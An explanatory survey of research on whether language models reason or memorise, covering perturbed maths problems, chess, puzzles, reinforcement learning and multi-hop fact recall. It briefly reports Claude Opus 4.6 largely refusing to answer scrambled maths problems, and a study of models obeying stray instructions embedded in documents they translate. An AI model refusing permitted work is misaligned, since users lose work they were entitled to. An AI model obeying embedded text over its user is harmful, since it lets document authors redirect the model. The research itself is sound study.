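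Adding irrelevant text avoids both problems because every step of the original solution still works. But maths problems rarely include numbers that don't matter, so a reader may reasonably try to use every number given. If the extra text looks like an instruction, the test measures which instructions a model obeys.

Golikov and colleagues took problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, and scrambled the text without changing the numbers or the logic. They used 13 reversible methods, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the models how to undo nearly all of them. Scores fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model.

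These drops don't show that the small model is bad at mathematics, because language models read tokens, not letters, and scattering the letters makes a text hard for them to read. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it wound up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past 32,000 tokens, and unscrambling a text uses some of those tokens.

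Finally, researchers can choose types of problems that have few examples. This is useful when a company keeps its training data secret, but rare problems may also be harder than common ones.

### Tests that larger models handle better

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) kept the problems unchanged but restricted how models could word their answers. Whenever a model's most likely next token would have started a new word, a program blocked it, and the model had to use its second most likely token. A model that depends on one familiar way of writing out a solution should fail, while one that can solve the problem in other words should recover.

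The table shows how many GSM8K problems each Qwen2.5 model still solved, as a percentage of those it had solved without interference. Base models have had only pretraining, while instruction-tuned ones have also had post-training.

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 11% | – |
| 3 billion | 23% | – |
| 7 billion | 8% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 52% | – |
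| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

Larger models generally did better, but the largest scored 39%, down from 59% for the next largest. The researchers tested most sizes on only 100 problems, so small differences mean little. This drop is probably not just chance, since a similar one (53% to 38%) appeared when the models chose tokens partly at random. It might still be a side effect of compression, because the researchers stored the parameters at only four bits each to save memory, and checked the effect of this on Qwen models only up to 14 billion parameters.

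Post-training mattered at least as much as size. It added 34 points at 32 billion parameters, while more than doubling the parameters from there added nothing. The effect of post-training also varied between families. Llama 3.1 8B kept 14% of its solutions before instruction tuning and 16% after, but the 70B version went from 36% to 75%.

When Llama 3.1 8B failed, it often repeated itself or never reached a final answer. Simple arithmetic mistakes were less common. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from awkward wording as well as how well it reasons. On programming problems, nearly every model's score fell to zero, because no synonym can replace a keyword such as "return".

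In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the working instead of the problem. They gave 13 models the first steps of a GSM8K solution, changed in one of five ways, and had them finish it. In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons, and the supplied working gave the sum as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the wrong number a typo and corrected it.

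The table gives the retained share for the smallest model and for GPT-5.2. The last column gives the average gain for a tenfold increase in parameters, across all 13 models.

| Disturbance | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 28% | 93% | 19.4 points |
| Changed units | 60% | 92% | 6.5 points |
| Missing steps | 81% | 100% | 3.1 points |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 92% | 100% | 2.6 points |
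| Irrelevant extra steps | 94% | 100% | 0.6 points |

The gains in the last column are small mainly where the small models lost little accuracy, so the column doesn't show which weaknesses scale can and can't fix. Ministral 3B kept 94% of its accuracy despite the irrelevant steps, so a larger model could improve on it by only six points.

Changed units are a better candidate for a lasting weakness, since GPT-5.2 kept slightly less of its accuracy than Ministral 8B did. But many of the questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of hours may have been correct. The gains are also approximate, because the sizes of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models are not public and the researchers assumed 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters for most of them.

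### Tests where size does not help, or does harm

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore stray instructions. A user might ask for a translation of a document that contains an old editorial note such as "output as JSON". The model should treat the note as part of the text. Each document contained three such instructions, and a model passed only if it ignored all of them and did the task properly.

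When Qwen3 models answered without written reasoning, their pass rate fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. Larger models seem to be better at spotting possible instructions, which they then follow. A model that doesn't recognise the note as an instruction can't be distracted by it. So this result shows that larger models can behave worse, but not that they reason worse.

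Su and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to a distracted answer relative to a correct one. This relative probability rose as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which could explain the falling scores. But all the distracted answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and larger members of the family may assign its answers higher probability because they write more like it.

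Training reduced the weakness. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the request and the document came in one message. The researchers had trained it only on this format, but the skill carried over when the request came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. There, the pass rate rose from 60% to 75.5%. These gains fit the exposure explanation better than the architecture explanation.

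Written reasoning made the ordinary Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, worse at ignoring distractions, but it helped all three mixture-of-experts models. Su and colleagues caution that they had no ordinary model as large as the largest mixture-of-experts model, so they couldn't separate the effect of design from that of size.

Golikov and colleagues found a different weakness when they put several unaltered, unrelated maths problems into one prompt and scored only the last answer. Accuracy fell for all five open models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters. In the models whose attention the researchers measured, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. The researchers blame the standard attention design, which has no reliable way to ignore finished problems. But the five models came from several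 developers and differed in training as well as size, so the experiment can't show precisely how size affects the weakness. It also provides little evidence about the effect of familiarity, because the problems themselves stayed the same.

### Chess positions without precedents

Researchers can use chess to vary how familiar a problem is without knowing what a model trained on. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, collected 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. New but game-like positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the third kind, the researchers placed pieces at random on the board.

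Each move's score was the number of centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, it lost compared with the best move. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The models below used little or no written reasoning.

| Measure | Familiar | New but game-like | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Fall in average loss, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 9% |
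| Fall in average loss, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 70% | 11% | 6% |

Newer models improved far more on familiar positions than on random ones, as one would expect if progress came mostly from learning more patterns. But the newer models differ from their predecessors in more than size.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that the illegal moves are the stronger evidence because the rules are the same on every board. But the rules may be harder to apply on some boards. For example, a random arrangement can put the player whose turn it is in check, which makes most moves illegal. Some of the answers counted as illegal moves for Claude were also in the wrong notation. For a better comparison, Pleiss and colleagues suggest that future work use rare positions that can arise in real games and have the same pieces and number of legal moves as familiar ones.

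The researchers also let GPT-5 reason at greater length. Its average loss fell by 77% on familiar positions and 65% on random ones, and they conclude that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. The absolute reductions weaken that conclusion. By the researchers' figures, reasoning reduced the loss by about 40 centipawns per move on familiar positions and about 550 on random ones, so it helped most where GPT-5 had the least to remember. GPT-5 still played the random positions badly, losing about three pawns' worth per move.

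### Why the results point in different directions

Larger models can do better on one of these tests and worse on another because the tests disturb different things. A larger model can probably word a solution in more ways and catch more arithmetic errors, so it handles blocked words and faulty working better. It also responds more readily to instructions, which hurts its performance when they are irrelevant to the problem. Adding parameters doesn't by itself make a model ignore finished problems that remain in its context.

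Some comparisons by size also isolate the effect of size better than others. Kamijo and colleagues and Su and colleagues compared models within one family, whereas Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal mixed models from seven companies. Post-training can change the results as much as size does, so we can't tell from a comparison across companies how much of the difference comes from the number of parameters.

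A direct test of the resource explanation would make problems less familiar and compare several sizes of one model, trained in the same way. Most of these studies do only one of these. The chess study varies familiarity but compares model generations, while the experiments on blocked words and stray instructions compare sizes but keep the problems familiar. The test of whether models repeat old answers after a problem's numbers change comes closer to doing both. The 32-billion-parameter model repeated them less often than smaller models did, which is modest evidence in favour of scale.

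### Do larger or reinforcement-trained models work differently inside?

A model's internal numbers can sometimes show whether it has learned a rule or a long list of cases, which a score can't. In the OLMo models that learned to compare tokens, Huang and colleagues found the hidden order of the 100 tokens laid out along a single direction in the first layer. A model can then compare two tokens it has never seen together by checking which lies further along, something a memorised list of pairs wouldn't allow. Larger models developed this structure sooner, and models that had it did better on unseen pairs. At least for this simple task, size helped models learn a rule and not just more examples.

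It is harder to tell how larger models differ on real problems. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared the written reasoning of larger and smaller versions of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and had Gemini 3 Pro explain why the larger model did better. A common explanation was that the larger model worked out which conditions an answer had to meet and used them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller model relied on trial and error. But they used only questions that the larger model solved much more often, and they told Gemini which model was right. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, looked inside two Llama models and found a large change between 8 and 70 billion parameters for legal questions but not for maths or science, though the two models also came from different releases.

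The most detailed evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, in which Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses. The models found the best move in at most 8% of positions before training, even with help formatting their answers, and in 27% to 76% afterwards. Judging by the scores alone, the models seem to have learned strategy.

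Nagar and Tan then used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. Before reinforcement learning, the probes already identified whose turn it was and how far the game had gone with perfect accuracy. They were less accurate at detecting whether a player had to block or could force a win, and reinforcement learning did not improve this. It mainly made facts that were already present, such as the stage of the game, more prominent. The trained models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a board only 57% of the time, although some mismatches could be due to boards with several equally good moves.

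A probe can find a fact that the model never uses, so Nagar and Tan also changed the model's internal numbers directly. They took pairs of similar boards with different best moves and, while the model processed one board, copied in the numbers from the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the model seems to choose its move in its later layers.

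The probes could miss strategy that a model works out while writing, because Nagar and Tan took their readings before the model began its answer. The models are also tiny by current standards. Still, one finding shows what probing can add to a score. When the models were given boards that cannot occur in a real game, the probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer they read, but the models played on as if the boards were legal. The models already had the information and lacked training to act on it. A low score alone would suggest that they couldn't tell the boards apart, and that they might need more parameters or a different design.

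## What do harder problems and repeated attempts reveal?

Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rules fixed and add steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The same method works for any number of disks, so a model that has learned it should be able to solve taller stacks, whereas a model that only remembers solutions to small puzzles should fail. But a longer solution also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so it could fail because it hasn't learned the method or because it made one bad move in a thousand.

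Nouha Dziri and colleagues made an early version of the sceptical claim in *Faith and Fate* (2023), which covered multiplication of long numbers, logic grid puzzles and an optimisation problem. They argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to pieces of computation in the training data, without necessarily learning a general method. They also argued that errors accumulate, so accuracy falls quickly as problems grow. Accumulating errors would reduce the accuracy of even a model that knew the right method.

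### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied this kind of test to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size of four puzzles and checked every move with a simulator. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a block-stacking puzzle, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

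With equal token budgets, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored about zero on the hardest. The collapse came at very different lengths:

| Puzzle | Size at which models began to collapse | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
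| River Crossing | 3 actors and 3 agents | 11 |

The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping spelled out the solution procedure, so that the models only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

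Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes about a third as many moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. If so, the River Crossing failure is better evidence of limited exposure than of a general limit on reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that the models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs cannot all cross with a boat that holds three. Apple dropped these cases from its revised paper but maintains that the result stands, because most models already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

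Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. Models sometimes broke off a list of moves, saying they wanted to avoid making it too long. But at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and even one for twelve disks would fit within 64,000. Lawsen therefore argues that models stop before they have to. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list but not an early illegal move, and in Apple's eight-disk puzzles the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255. Randomness in picking tokens doesn't explain the collapse either, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks with the randomness switched off. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

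The block-stacking test had a different flaw. Its prompt asked for the shortest plan, but the simulator accepted any valid plan, which is much easier to find.

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's team replied that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That objection has some merit, since the program is a standard exercise for students. Still, the result shows that the models had the method in some form and failed when they had to carry it out move by move.

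Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fixed the most obvious problems. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

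The results for River Crossing were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, which can take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a four-seat boat, one pair can ferry all the others across by repeating the same trip, but five pairs with a three-seat boat have very few safe sequences of moves. Gemini also had little trouble with small two-seat puzzles, where the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs, so that collapse was a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

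The Tower of Hanoi result held up better than the rest of Apple's paper. Neither shorter answers nor a supplied algorithm prevented the model from failing. But both experiments used models from the first half of 2025, and later models can carry out much longer procedures, at least on simpler tasks.

### Is failure on long tasks only unreliability?

The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken offered an explanation more than a year before Apple's paper. In their interview with Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Douglas said AI agents hadn't taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability", meaning the step from 90% success to 99% and then 99.9%. A model that usually gets each step right will still fail most long tasks. A somewhat larger model might add the missing nine, and agents could suddenly start working even though the training loss had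 barely changed.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* illustrates this with a 5% error rate per step over 15 steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and one error ruins the task, the chance of finishing t steps is pᵗ. Halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% raises success over 15 steps from 46% to 68%.

The same assumptions give the length of task that a model can finish with a chosen success rate s, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

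H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 15 steps | Steps at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 7 |
| 95% | 46% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 68% | 27 |
| 99% | 86% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a single-step test. On this view, occasional errors on individual steps are enough to explain a collapse on long puzzles, and scale should fix it.

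This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent, though. Suppose a model solves half of all problems perfectly and gets each step of the others right 90% of the time. Its average success per step is 95%, as before, but it finishes 15 steps in 60% of cases, not 46%, because its errors are concentrated in half of the problems. More scale would then help only if it fixed whatever makes those problems hard. The error rate may also change as a task goes on, in which case we can't predict a model's score on long tasks from its score on short ones.

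Apple's Tower of Hanoi results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. Even if that meant only 95% success, a constant error rate would predict 66% success on the 255 moves needed for eight disks. But almost none of the solutions it tried in its chain of thought were correct at eight disks or more. Each move became more error-prone as the stack grew, possibly because more disks are harder to keep track of, or because the model wrote too little reasoning for a puzzle of that size.

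A cleaner test would make every step equally hard and count errors separately for the first step, the tenth and the hundredth. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested several sizes of two open model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and at first had them answer without written reasoning.

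All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without a mistake, with no sign of diminishing gains across the sizes tested. This is good evidence for the resource explanation, because the task needs no stored facts and the smaller models could already do a single step. Combining several answers from a model did not reproduce the benefit of size.

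But the error rate rose over the course of the task. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate after 100 turns than at the start, so the length of the text itself lowered accuracy. This drop almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A history full of mistakes lowered accuracy further, and larger models did not reduce this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. It may occur because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a run of errors.

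An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) looks similar, though it doesn't establish the cause. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. Its moves were correct up to move 22, but then it put a disk on top of a smaller one. It kept making illegal moves for another 40 turns and stopped at move 63, where its output incorrectly stated that all the disks had arrived.

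Self-conditioning matters for the reliability argument only when the model can still recover from a mistake, as it can in most real work. If one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success depends only on the error rate while everything is still correct, which scale improved. Written reasoning reduced self-conditioning, but increasing model size did not. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have ignored the earlier answers, since their chains of thought did not refer back to them. Deleting the history also helped models that don't use written reasoning.

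Written reasoning also made the greatest difference to how many additions a model could do in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words at once. With it, these models got the sum right at least 80% of the time up to the following lengths:

| Model | Steps in a single answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
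| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. That rules out the explanation that language models simply can't carry out long procedures. The sum is an easier test than the Tower of Hanoi, however, because the additions can be done in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the previous one. Sinha and colleagues also note that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

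### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at the same problem can separate a missing ability from an unreliable one. Researchers use two measures. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. Two hypothetical models can have the same ordinary score but differ on both:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
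|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem with a 90% chance | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always solves nine problems in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The unreliable model could solve every problem with repeated attempts if someone checked its answers. The other model will fail the tenth problem however many times it tries, but its owner can fully trust it on the other nine.

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions, reports both how often models succeed at least once and how often they succeed consistently. Kelly and colleagues grouped the 544 questions into families of four close variants. The best five models, which got almost everything right on a single try, succeeded at least once in four attempts in every family. Their scores for consistent success ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest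 Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. More importantly, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that misreads the picture will get this wrong however well it reasons, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. So most of the failures the exam now measures in the best models are not failures of reasoning.

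*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated questions from several standard tests in different wordings, using 21 models. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the median model got 94% right in the original wording. Of the problems it missed, it solved 64% in at least one other wording and 28% in most other wordings. The 28% is more informative, because a model that gets many tries will sometimes succeed by luck. But 18% of its correct answers became wrong in at least one rewording. The original wording didn't systematically favour the models on any of the tests, as it should have if they had relied mainly on remembering the exact text.

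### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The same two measures are central to a dispute about how reasoning models improve. Reinforcement learning clearly raises the chance that a model solves a problem on its first attempt. It could do this by teaching the model something new, or by making it more likely to choose a solution it could already find.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better on one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems, since training can make a model's answers less varied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why one might expect this. The model learns from its own successful attempts,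 so it learns nothing from problems it never solves, which are the ones that require new ability. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limitation.

A close look at individual problems supports Yue's group. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards. The researchers then gave the untrained model more attempts:

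| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the untrained model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 64 | 100% |

Training had thus made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But these problems are easy for today's models, and even before training, the model solved almost a quarter of them on a single random attempt. They can't show how training affects performance on problems that a base model hardly ever solves.

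The main reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* offers some support. Much of the early gain in its experiments came from learning the required answer format. But when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% under lenient marking that did not depend on format. The gain was real, but it does not by itself show that the model could solve any problem that the base model couldn't solve in many attempts.

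*KARL* (2026) makes a stronger claim for models that work as agents, over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, a model did as well in one attempt as the base model in its best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of 16. Some training problems went from no successes in 16 attempts to at least one. The paper calls this direct evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts are too few to show that. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Yue's argument concerns what happens with far more attempts.

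Very large numbers of attempts cause the opposite problem. Answers to the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. A base model that appears to catch up after that many attempts may have guessed some of its answers. The fairest tests would use problems whose solutions are easy to check but too long to guess, such as puzzles or proofs.

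Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that ordinary models nearly matched reasoning models on the MATH-500 competition problems when both used the same total number of tokens. The gap was larger on AIME problems from 2024 and larger still on those from 2025, although people found the 2025 contest easier. This is possibly because the older problems had leaked into the training data, which would have let the ordinary models rely partly on memory. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models kept a clear advantage with equal numbers of tokens. On these puzzles, at least, they did more than pick out answers that the ordinary models would soon have found through repeated attempts.

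*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a problem is to what the base model can already solve. Training mostly helps the model select correct solutions to problems it sometimes solves, and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. The survey also cites evidence that learning from a stronger model's solutions lets a model solve problems it previously failed even with many attempts, which fits the exposure explanation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) further narrows the difference between the trained and base models to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

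The way reliability compounds over many steps may explain why both sides find support. Suppose training raises a model's success on each step from 50% to 95%. The base model could already do every step, so on single steps training has only made it more reliable. On a problem with 15 such steps, success rises from about one in 33,000 to 46%. Given 64 attempts, the base model would solve that problem only 0.2% of the time, so training would seem to have added a new ability. With 50 steps, the base model would need about 10¹⁵ attempts, too many to run in practice.

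## Do larger models get better at combining facts they already know?

Anyone who knows that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Yoko Ono married him can easily answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this question to illustrate that language models can answer such questions if they first write down that the performer is Lennon, but often fail if they have to answer immediately.

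Two-step questions are probably the cleanest measured case of the reasoning gap. A researcher can ask for each fact separately, and if the model knows both but gets the combined question wrong, ignorance can't be the reason. The questions are also short and in plain English, so they avoid most of the side effects that complicate scrambled texts and long puzzles.

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave this failure a name and a measure:

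compositionality gap = questions with both parts right but the whole wrong ÷ all questions with both parts right

Suppose a large model knows both facts behind 80 of 100 questions and combines them correctly 32 times. It misses the other 48, so its compositionality gap is 48 out of 80, or 60%. A smaller model might know both facts behind only 20 of the questions and combine them correctly 8 times, which is also a gap of 60%. The larger model scores four times as high on the two-step questions, but only because it knows more facts.

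Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on combining facts that were unlikely to have appeared together in the training text. As the models grew, they improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them, and the compositionality gap did not shrink. For models of that generation, this was strong evidence against the resource explanation.

### Better tests on real facts

A model can answer correctly without combining facts. *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, for example, appear together in many articles, so a model could associate them directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds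 of question take two steps, so a limited number of layers can't by itself explain the difference.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later built a test that also has three-step and four-step questions. A typical question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Others use a number to pick out a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, or a Nobel or Oscar winner by year. A further step might be to give the state's motto or the winner's birthday. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%. Greenblatt avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is common enough to work almost as another name for Andrew Johnson.

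| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4, so newer models did not always do better. Opus 4.5 still answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. If Gemini knew the single facts about as well as Opus 4.5, its compositionality gap on two-step questions was about 40%.

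Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and marked the reply wrong if any reasoning came back. However, the service that relayed the requests might not have reported all of the reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. The near-chance scores on four-step questions support that judgement, because a model that was reasoning should have solved many of them. The awkward setup could also have lowered the scores.

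Unreliability in connecting facts explains the three-step scores fairly well. If Gemini makes each connection 60% of the time, it should answer 36% of three-step questions, which need two connections, and it answered 34%. But the same calculation predicts 22% for four-step questions, where it did little better than chance. Perhaps one forward pass can fit only a limited number of lookups. The four-step questions may also be harder because they tend to go through obscure middle answers, such as the day of the month on which an actress was born.

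### Where the combination fails

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It can therefore follow a chain of facts when those facts are in its prompt.

Opus 4.5 can also recall two facts at once from memory. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, the model was right 85.7% of the time. Neither number depends on the other, so the model can look up both in parallel. It seems to have the most trouble recalling a fact about something it has just worked out.

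Studies of models' internals also support this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found models often retrieve the correct middle answer, but the higher layers fail to use it. For example, a model might work out "Lennon" in a late layer, after the layers that could supply his wife's name have already run.

### Meaningless extra tokens

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini in the table include help from filler. After each question, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer. These are the scores with and without them:

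| Model and question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, two steps | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three steps | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two steps | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three steps | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* reports a similar benefit from repetition in mathematics.

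The model doesn't write the filler, so it can't store intermediate results in the filler's words as it can in a chain of thought. It processes all the filler tokens together, each through the same number of layers, so filler allows more parallel computation but adds no serial depth. Since filler nearly doubled some scores, a shortage of layers can't have caused all the failures.

Filler tokens don't always help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026; "CoT" stands for "chain of thought") tested them on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 500 filler tokens, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. With 10, its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming fell by 14 points.

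### A forecast from January 2023

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted in January 2023 that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. To make this testable, Gao posted questions on the prediction market Manifold. One was whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. A harder one required the model to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube, then name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

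Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

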